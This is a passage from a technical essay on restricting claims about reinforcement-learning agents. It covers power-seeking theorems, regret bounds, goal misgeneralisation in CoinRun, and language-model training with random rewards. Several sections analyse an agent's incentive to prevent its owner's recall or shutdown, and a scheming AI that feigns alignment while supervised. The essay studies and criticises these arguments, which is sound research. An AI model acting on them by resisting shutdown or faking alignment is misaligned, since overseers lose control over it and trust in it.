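The assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random is harder to defend. In CoinRun, most reward functions that fit the training data assign arbitrary values to unfamiliar screens and favour neither the coin nor the end of the level. Yet the real agent ran to the end, so it had carried a simple pattern over from training. The theorem narrows the set of goals to those that fit the training data, but still treats all of those goals alike.

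### Who draws the goals

The main objection to this approach is that designers and training don't sample goals evenly. If designers give the scrapyard the highest reward nine times out of ten, nine out of ten optimal carts turn left, even though three quarters of each orbit favours turning right. Turner and colleagues anticipated this, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

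In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) supports the objection by using himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, only a quarter of the possible rearrangements favour helping, but this hardly makes him more dangerous. Whether he could easily have become a robber depends on how he came to have his values, and the theorems don't model learning.

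He also shows that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose the owner divides the scrapyard into 100 parking bays, each with its own reward. The left turn now leads to 100 final states and the right turn to three, so the best state is on the left in 100/103, or 97%, of the arrangements. Thorstad's version, "Dreamland", replaces the shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy substitute for shutdown. But a sensible agent might see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do.

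The second answer is more plausible, and it applies to the original theorems too. A thousand ways to stay alive count as a thousand options only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. Counting goals sensibly therefore requires knowing which differences between outcomes trained agents care about.

Thorstad separately objects to the step from power to catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent could also count as seeking power under the formal definition by putting itself in a better position to save whales or benefit humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower others.

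One reply to the bank example is to include Thorstad's scruples in his reward function, since it is supposed to cover everything he values. A scrupulous agent then has one of the many possible goals, and the question is again how often training produces such goals. Thorstad thinks language models give grounds for optimism. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is one conversation with one model, and it tests the model's answer about a plan, not its behaviour when it has the means to carry one out. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that an AI may know what people want and still not act on it.

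### Turner's later caution and the defenders' replies

In that doctoral thesis, Turner predicted from the theorems that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world, and he put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and thinks the work on retargetability is more likely to apply to realistic agents.

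His later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* goes further and criticises a related argument. Some researchers argue that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to be aligned while it plans to gain power, because so many possible goals would motivate scheming. The essay says this counting argument provides "~0 evidence". That criticism is of the argument about scheming, and the theorems remain valid. But anyone who uses the theorems to predict what training will produce makes a similar inference, from the number of possible goals to the probability of getting one of them.

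One reply is that training does sample goals unevenly, but favours the dangerous ones. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a policy with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce the misaligned goals that motivated its good behaviour. This explains how such goals could persist once a policy had them and understood that people were supervising it, but not how often they would arise.

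*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues from expected value instead of counting goals. Suppose a cart's delivery is worth 10, but its owner recalls it one time in five, making the delivery worth nothing. The expected value is 8, so preventing recalls would be worth up to 2 to the cart. The same reasoning applies to any goal that requires the agent to keep working, however rare that goal is. Clark can therefore set aside an objection from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also considers agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave more options for later, but concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds to an agent acting to promote its own survival.

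Clark's argument applies only if the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake. If the owner recalls the cart only when its brakes have failed and the delivery would have been worth nothing anyway, the cart gains nothing by preventing recalls. The goal also must not depend on the welfare of whoever can override the agent. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size. If disabling the recall lowers the cart's reward by 3, the cart should leave the recall alone. Clark also considers it an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

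## Restricting the claim by environment

A claim about agents can restrict the environment while leaving the algorithm and the goal open. One example is "Given enough experience, a good learning algorithm does almost as well as the best policy." This claim needs the restriction, which people often omit, because it is false even in some very small environments.

### Two doors

An agent has to open one of two doors, and it can't go back once it has gone through. In the first environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and the right door leads to 0 for ever. In the second environment, the doors are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it has taken a step behind one of the doors. If it opens the left door with probability q, its expected loss over m steps is (1 − q)m in the first environment and qm in the second. The two losses add up to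 m, so the expected loss is at least m/2 in at least one of the environments.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this example, which goes back to Marcus Hutter, to explain regret, the expected reward an agent misses by not following the best policy for its environment. A class of environments is learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning that its average regret per step shrinks to zero. The class containing only these two environments is not learnable.

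Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They sort the ways around it into three groups: assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it enough prior knowledge to avoid the fatal ones, or let it ask for help. Most theorems assume that the agent can recover.

### A regret bound and its terms

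Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a well-known guarantee of this sort for an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm keeps track of all the Markov decision processes that are plausible given its data, and follows a policy that is nearly optimal for the most favourable of them. An action it has rarely tried therefore looks attractive until experience shows otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps is at most

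34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Regret here is T times the best achievable average reward, minus the reward the algorithm collected. The diameter D is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest.

If the diameter D is finite, the agent can recover from any mistake in about D steps. Theorists call a process with this property communicating. The two-door environment has an infinite diameter because no policy leads from one side to the other, so the bound does not apply. If the agent could escape from the bad side with probability 1/1,000 at each step, and the good side had a similar exit, the diameter would be about 1,000 and the bound would apply.

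The guarantee describes how regret grows and is very loose at practical scales. For 20 states, 5 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds T, and is therefore uninformative, until about 6 billion steps. After a trillion steps, it limits the average loss to about 0.08 per step. Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable, since Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) in some environment with those parameters, once S, A, D and T are large enough. Later work, including *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), is also limited to communicating processes.

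### Guarantees that cover traps

Some guarantees hold for the two doors, but only because of how they measure success. Asymptotic optimality requires an agent's expected future reward to approach the highest it can still achieve from its current situation. Behind the wrong door all actions are equally good, so the agent meets this requirement whatever it does. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) makes the same point about an agent that destroys itself on the first step. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) add in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure in it.

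*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) proposes a worst-case standard, under which an agent need only achieve the average reward that remains attainable with certainty after any sequence of actions. In the two-door example, that reward is 0, and every policy achieves it.

Leike and colleagues also define recoverability for environments that need not be Markov decision processes. Their definition compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy until time t and then switches to the optimal one with an agent that follows the optimal policy from the beginning. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values from time t onwards shrinks to zero as t grows. This can depend on the discounting. Suppose the cart can always get back to a job that gives a reward of 1 a day, but may need ten days without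 reward to do so. With a fixed γ of 0.9, being ten days away always loses 65% of the value of the future (1 − 0.9¹⁰), however late it happens, so the environment is not recoverable. If the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes, the share of future value lost in those ten days eventually becomes negligible.

Discounting can also cause large regret in an agent that knows its environment perfectly. An agent with γ = 0.5 might be offered either a reward of 3 today and nothing afterwards, or a reward of 1 every day. It values the second option at 2, so it takes the 3. Its undiscounted regret after m days is m − 3. A claim that "the optimal agent" has low regret therefore also requires a recoverable environment.

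Plaut and colleagues don't assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They assume instead that it has a mentor. When the agent meets a situation unlike any it has seen, it can ask what the mentor would do, so in the two-door example it asks once. The agent must also be able to transfer knowledge between similar states, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that isn't too complex. Under these assumptions, both the number of questions and the regret relative to the mentor grow more slowly than time, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

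This is an exception to the usual restriction, but the guaranteed improvement is slow. The regret bound grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring other factors, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1 and about 4 million times as many if n is 10. Regret is measured against the mentor's performance, so an agent with a bad mentor can satisfy the theorem and still do badly.

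### The cost of exploration

Recoverable environments can still take very many attempts to learn. For example, a lock might require 20 binary choices in a row and give a reward of 1 if all are correct. It resets after each attempt, so no mistake is permanent. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average, or over a billion if the lock requires 30 choices.

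How many fewer attempts a better learner needs depends on the feedback from the lock. If the lock visibly jams at the first wrong choice, each failed attempt reveals one correct choice, and a systematic learner opens the lock by the 21st attempt. If the lock gives no feedback until the end of an attempt, a learner can do no better than avoid repeating combinations, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average when all combinations are equally likely.

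The jam doesn't help an agent that explores badly. Q-learning with all its estimates at 0 and ties broken at random still needs about a million attempts at the visible lock, because every estimate stays at 0 until the first success. So "agents learn to open locks that jam visibly" is false without a restriction on exploration as well. (A pretrained model may begin with much better guesses than a coin toss, which is a matter of the training regime.)

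### What the structural conditions classify

For the visible lock, a learner can keep a table with a separate record for each position. If it sees the lock through a camera and no two pictures are identical, a table with one record per picture is useless, although the underlying problem is just as simple. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced a measure of this simplicity.

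Bellman rank is defined for a set of candidate value functions, each of which estimates the value of acting in a situation. A candidate's Bellman error is the gap between that estimate and the sum of the reward received and the candidate's estimate for the next situation. The average error depends on which situations the agent reaches, and therefore on its policy. These averages form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate. The rank is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others as weighted sums. If the rank is 3 and a candidate's average error is zero under three policies whose rows produce the others, it is zero under every policy in the table.

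At each step, the camera lock is either jammed or still on course. Every average mixes the errors in those two conditions, so the rank is at most 2 for each step, however many pictures there are. Jiang and colleagues give an algorithm that learns near-optimal behaviour. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the relevant parameters and doesn't depend on the number of distinct observations. This result doesn't limit the computing time.

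A low Bellman rank is sufficient for efficient learning but not necessary, so a high rank doesn't imply that a problem is hard. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) notes that conditions of this type essentially work for generalised linear models and are not necessary in general.

The decision-estimation coefficient is an attempt at a condition that works in both directions. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) describes it as a function of a class of possible environments, a reference model (in practice, the learner's current estimate) and a scale γ, which here is not a discount factor. The learner chooses a probability distribution over policies, and an opponent then chooses the environment M from the class that makes the following as large as possible:

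expected shortfall in M − γ × expected information

The shortfall is how much worse the chosen policy does than the best policy for M. The information is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the outcome predictions of M and the reference model differ. The coefficient is the lowest value that the learner can limit the opponent to. It is small if the learner's actions would soon reveal any environment in which it would do badly.

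For the lock that shows nothing until the end, the class has one environment for each of the 1,048,576 combinations, and the reference model can be a lock that never gives a reward. Whatever distribution the learner chooses, some combination has a probability of at most 1/1,048,576. If that combination is the right one, the learner almost always fails and almost never learns anything. The coefficient is 1 − (1 + 2γ)/1,048,576, which is still 0.998 at γ = 1,000 and approaches 0 only as γ nears half a million. The upper bound on regret is roughly T times the coefficient plus γ times the estimation error, so for any γ, one of the two terms is large until T reaches the millions.

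According to *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), the coefficient is both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning. But the upper and lower bounds match only up to estimation error, and the ridge bandit paper notes that both can be loose in their dependence on the problem's dimension. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) emphasizes that the same coefficient limits every algorithm and determines how much one particular algorithm explores.

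Both measures classify learning problems rather than agents. A learning problem here is a set of possible environments and, for Bellman rank, also a set of value functions. A low value of either measure means that some algorithm can learn from few samples. It doesn't imply that PPO can, or that two agents with equally high rewards will behave alike in a new environment.

### Hidden states and endless change

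The lock that hides its jam is a simple case of partial observation. The agent sees how many choices it has made but not whether they were right, so its latest observation no longer summarises the past. Theorems that cover partial observation give weaker guarantees. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, weighted by how probable each now seems, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that its regret is sublinear in any recoverable environment from a countable class, under mild conditions on the discounting. The class can include partially observed environments that aren't Markov decision processes, but the theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't limit how long learning takes. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* has a guarantee for every computable environment, but no computable policy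 can have that guarantee, so the agent itself isn't computable.

Partial observation can also make a fixed environment look like a changing one. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) consider ten Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different rewards and transitions. At every step, the environment has a 0.001 chance of switching to another of the ten, and the agent isn't told which one is active. In 250 runs, a Q-learning agent with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than one whose step size shrank to zero. The convergence theorem for tables requires a shrinking step size, which is a disadvantage here.

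Abel and colleagues use this case to illustrate a general definition. It starts from a basis, a set of simpler agents such as all the fixed policies that a table of action-values can produce. One can view a learning agent as switching between members of the basis in response to experience. The agent "sometimes reaches" the basis if, in some possible course of events, it settles on one member permanently. An agent that can never settle in this way is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are continual learning agents. The ten switching processes qualify because any fixed policy becomes suboptimal after a switch.

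Whether a problem is continual depends on the basis. Suppose the market sometimes changes its payment without notice, and the basis contains two agents, "always take the long route" and "always take the short route". The best cart keeps switching between them. If we add a third agent, with a memory, that follows the best cart's switching rule, the best cart is now in the basis. It therefore counts as settled, and the problem is no longer continual, although neither the market nor the cart's behaviour has changed. Abel and colleagues prove a general version of this and reply that the basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what designers can build. This is reasonable, but the claim that "the environment requires continual learning" is still incomplete until its author names the basis.

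Regret bounds for changing environments assume a limit on how much the environment changes. If the process stays constant within each of ℓ periods and its diameter never exceeds D, a version of UCRL2 that restarts on a schedule has a regret of at most 65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √(A log(T/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed number of periods, this bound is sublinear in T. If the process has a 0.001 chance of changing at each step, ℓ is about T/1,000, and the bound grows faster than T. The theorem therefore guarantees sublinear regret in a market whose prices change five times, but not in one whose prices keep changing every few years.

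### Behaviour outside the training levels

All of these results concern agents that learn in the environment where they are judged. Claims about trained policies usually concern new situations, which calls for a description of the training and test environments together. A contextual decision process is a family of decision processes with the same states and actions, in which a context θ, fixed for the whole episode, determines the start state and the transitions. In a video game, θ is the level. Training draws levels from one probability distribution, and deployment draws them from another. (Jiang and colleagues use the same term with a different emphasis, calling each observation a context.)

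CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of the level and has to avoid monsters and obstacles. A coin is the only source of reward. The program generates each level from a number, so it can produce as many as needed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents cope with new levels. In this original version, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers later moved the coin, agents still ran to the end of the level.

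In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels with PPO. The agents saw only the pixels, and reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents generally ignored it but still dodged the obstacles competently. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward. In a failure of ability, the agent instead dies or gets stuck.

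Getting the coin and going to the right end both fit the training levels, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Something else must have determined which behaviour the agent learned, presumably the network's and algorithm's tendency to learn some features more easily than others. A third possibility is that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through to the right.

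PPO trains a value estimate alongside the policy, and the two learned different things. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. A claim about "the agent's goal" in this experiment could therefore be true of the policy but false of the value estimate.

The same researchers trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Here the position was random throughout, and the training levels did not determine whether colour or shape mattered.

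Success rates in CoinRun are easy to misread without a baseline, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program that moved and jumped to the right at random, without looking at the screen, got the coin 55.50% of the time. The standard trained agent got it about 59% of the time, only 3.63 percentage points more, and that difference may reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

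### How much variation is enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralisation fell sharply, and more random placement reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

Neither figure supports a general rule. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Diverse training levels are not enough either, since the ordinary CoinRun levels already varied in almost every respect. The levels have to vary in a way that separates the intended goal from the alternative.

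*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise. A level is non-distinguishing for a true goal and a proxy goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores worse on the true goal than the best policy by more than a set amount. Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a share α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the optimum and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this policy. With α = 1%, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but it may lose nearly all the available reward in a deployment that consists mostly of distinguishing levels.

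This theorem proves only that misgeneralisation is possible. To see when it happens, the researchers used three grid mazes and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In one maze, the agent had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. With levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution, agents misgeneralised in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in the corner and key mazes.

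They also tested training the agent on levels chosen by an adversary, which searches for levels where the current policy has high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the agent sees more of them. In theory this solves the problem, because a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within ε of optimal under every distribution of levels in the family. The theorem assumes an ideal adversary, a policy that sees the whole level, and a reward that is still correct on the unusual levels.

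Real adversaries have to find the levels first. In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods prevented misgeneralisation at α = 1%. The best combination could edit levels and was given the highest achievable reward for each, and it was robust in all three mazes at every positive α tested. Without that information, the same method did worse than random sampling in the key maze. It estimated regret from the highest reward achieved in any earlier attempt at the level, and these estimates were misleading because agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests. The exploration problem therefore also affects the program that chooses the levels.

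### Writing a restriction that a reader can check

Phrases such as "in realistic environments" or "with diverse training" are too vague for a reader to tell whether a given case counts. The table gives some replacements.

| Property | Hard to check | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Mistakes are not fatal | From every state, some policy gets the cart back to the depot within three days on average |
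| Exploration | Rewards are sparse | The only reward follows 20 correct binary choices, and a wrong choice shows at once |
| Observation | The agent can see its surroundings | Each observation includes the weather and the market's current payment |
| Change | The environment is fairly stable | The payment changes at most five times in 1,000 days |
| Training levels | The levels are diverse | The coin is at the right end in 98% of levels and in a random reachable place in 2% |
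| Test levels | The agent faces new situations | The coin is in a random reachable place in every level |

A restriction must not refer to the result it is meant to predict. "Agents learn the intended goal in environments that teach it" is true by definition, because an environment where agents fail to learn the goal counts as one that did not teach it. The share of distinguishing levels avoids this problem because researchers can compute it before training, but it applies only to a particular pair of goals. Levels that distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the right end may not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching any round yellow object, so researchers have to name the alternative goals that the levels rule out.

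Suppose policies are trained with PPO from pixels, only on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end. One could claim that they collect randomly placed coins at most 10 percentage points more often than a program that moves right without seeing the screen. The lead of 3.63 points in *CoinRun* is consistent with this claim, and a single well-trained agent with a lead of 20 points would refute it. The claim does not cover agents with other experience of the test levels. In the same work, an agent that first collected images from 50 test levels, without any reward, later got the coin 71.70% of the time, 16.20 points above the baseline.

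## Restricting the claim by training regime

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained to predict trillions of tokens of text, which is far more prior experience than the CoinRun agent got from images of its test levels. A claim about what reinforcement learning does to language models is therefore partly a claim about what those models could already do. The class of systems the claim covers depends on the whole training regime: the starting model, the prompts, the reward signal, the update rule and the amount of training.

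### One cycle of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats the same cycle, often for hundreds of steps:

1. The software draws a prompt, such as an algebra problem, from a fixed set.
2. The model writes several responses to it, choosing each token at random according to its current probabilities.
3. A program extracts the final answer from each response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
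4. The learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less so.

The most common algorithm in these experiments is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO. It scores each response against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four responses is correct, its advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong response gets −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, including any false steps in a solution that reached the correct answer. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

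GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far an update can move the model. It stops pushing a token's probability up once the ratio of the new probability to the old one exceeds, say, 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio drops below 0.8.

Many developers add a penalty for departing from the starting model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as the average of

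r(x, y)/c − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, π_ref the starting model and c a constant. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities for responses have drifted apart. It is a standard result that the best policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/c) and rescales the products to add up to 1.

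With c = 0.2, the odds of a correct response are about 148 times higher under the optimal policy than under the base model. If the base model answers a problem correctly 1% of the time, the optimal policy does so 60% of the time. If the base model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy succeeds 1.5% of the time, and if the base model never succeeds, neither does the optimal policy. So with the penalty, the base model helps define the task. Without the penalty, it still determines which responses the model tries, and so which ones the algorithm can reinforce. The training prompts also matter, because the model gets direct feedback only on its responses to them.

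### Rewards from a coin toss

Suppose the program ignores the answer and tosses a coin to set each reward. Every response then has the same expected reward. The best policy with the penalty is the unchanged base model, while every policy is optimal without it, as with a constant reward. The task formulation therefore gives no reason to expect improvement.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, about 24 with rewards for incorrect answers, and 21.4 with random rewards. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

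The size of the gain depends on how one measures the untrained model's performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a model with improved reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with ordinary prompting. According to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, critics put the untrained model's score at 64.3% instead of the reported 49.4%. Measured from the higher figure, random rewards add only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training.

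Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a similar effect from the official chat template, the markers that lay out a conversation. Qwen's base models do much worse with the template than without it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent gains from reinforcement learning largely reflect adaptation to this format. In their replication, however, random rewards still raised Qwen's score but didn't help Llama, so the difference between the models remains unexplained.

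### Clipping and memorised answers

*Spurious Rewards*, in the version published in 2026, attributes the gain to clipping. Rewards decided by coin toss push each token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel on average, but clipping removes some of them. It blocks further upward pushes once a token's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and further downward pushes once it falls to 0.8 times that value. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible for a probability, so clipping can block only downward pushes on this token. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits in both directions, at 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes writing computer code as part of its reasoning.

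Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this explanation by training the same model on coin-toss rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Clipping's activation rate never exceeded 0.2%, and Chen and colleagues calculate that the raw training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because random pushes cancel over time while a small push in a constant direction accumulates.

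Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

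They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards to no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards to a rapid collapse. But besides being new, these problems differ from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations with awkward decimals, and the model got so few exactly right that the researchers had to reward it for coming close.

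In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. As they trained Qwen with incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. Yan and colleagues could strengthen or suppress Qwen's gains on contaminated problems by scaling the activity of particular neurons. Together with the partial-prompt results, this is good evidence that memorised answers account for much of Qwen's gain, but it doesn't show that random rewards can help only where a model has memorised the test.

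### Strong models and different checkpoints

Chen and colleagues think random rewards help models that are strong relative to the problems they train on. A distilled Llama model, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When the researchers trained the 7B model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. However, the distilled Llama is not a clean test because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, its base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

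Their theory starts from how much advantage coin tosses take away from correct responses. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, the average loss, before division by the standard deviation, is

n(G − n)/G

For groups of 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct. In each case, the loss equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given those responses. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but a smaller loss doesn't by itself make a model better.

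Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared starting models of the same design, using checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-7B. They trained each one for 500 steps with reinforcement learning on synthetic arithmetic problems, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gains. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the model hardly improved with either correct or random rewards. After 3,896 billion tokens, at the end of general pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average to a score of 2.5%, and random rewards added 4.3. The model then began mid-training, a stage with more curated and task-focused text. After five billion tokens of this stage, random rewards added 26.8 points on average to a score of 13.5%.

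The eight runs behind that last average varied widely, and the four that reached between 59.0% and 77.5% produced most of the gain. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Random rewards can therefore greatly improve OLMo-2 during mid-training, but they usually do not.

A model's initial score doesn't determine how it responds to training. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

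Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of the responses it generates by storing responses from two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same coin tosses. On the earlier checkpoint's responses, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On the later checkpoint's responses, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. So the model matters even when the training data are identical, which Chen and colleagues' theory doesn't predict. The 4.5-point gain comes almost entirely from one of the 16 runs, which reached 80.0%. The other 15 averaged about 14%, barely above where they started. The 13.7-point gain is more convincing because no single run accounts for it.

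### The same rewards with different prompts

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on held-out problems. Without the instruction, every evaluation in every run stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction elicits the behaviour that the coin tosses then act on, though it contains no information about any answer.

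Clay and colleagues used random rewards between 0 and 1 and varied the range of prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it was trained on 100 maths problems. When it was trained on 10,000 varied chat prompts, it improved very little on one maths benchmark and got worse on another. Clay and colleagues propose that with a narrow set of prompts, random rewards make the model's most likely responses even more likely. With a broad set, they suggest, the rewards reinforce arbitrary responses to many different prompts and gradually erase what the model has learned.

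Clay and colleagues' experiments with OLMo 3 show that narrow prompts don't guarantee a gain. After 400 training steps on 100 maths problems, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. After training on 10,000 mixed prompts, all three abilities collapsed. The model also saw each narrow prompt far more often because the narrow set was smaller, and Clay and colleagues consider this repetition part of the cause.

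These explanations can be combined. Random rewards seem to amplify some of what a model already does in response to the training prompts, and its score rises if that behaviour leads to correct answers, whether memorised or worked out. The role of clipping is still disputed. Whatever the explanation, the claim that reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning even with random rewards is false for OLMo 3 on those 100 problems.

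### Checkers that are partly wrong

Most real rewards are neither perfect nor random. In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe four configurations of common maths checkers that accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in other forms. If a checker's errors are random, theory predicts that the learning signal shrinks by the factor

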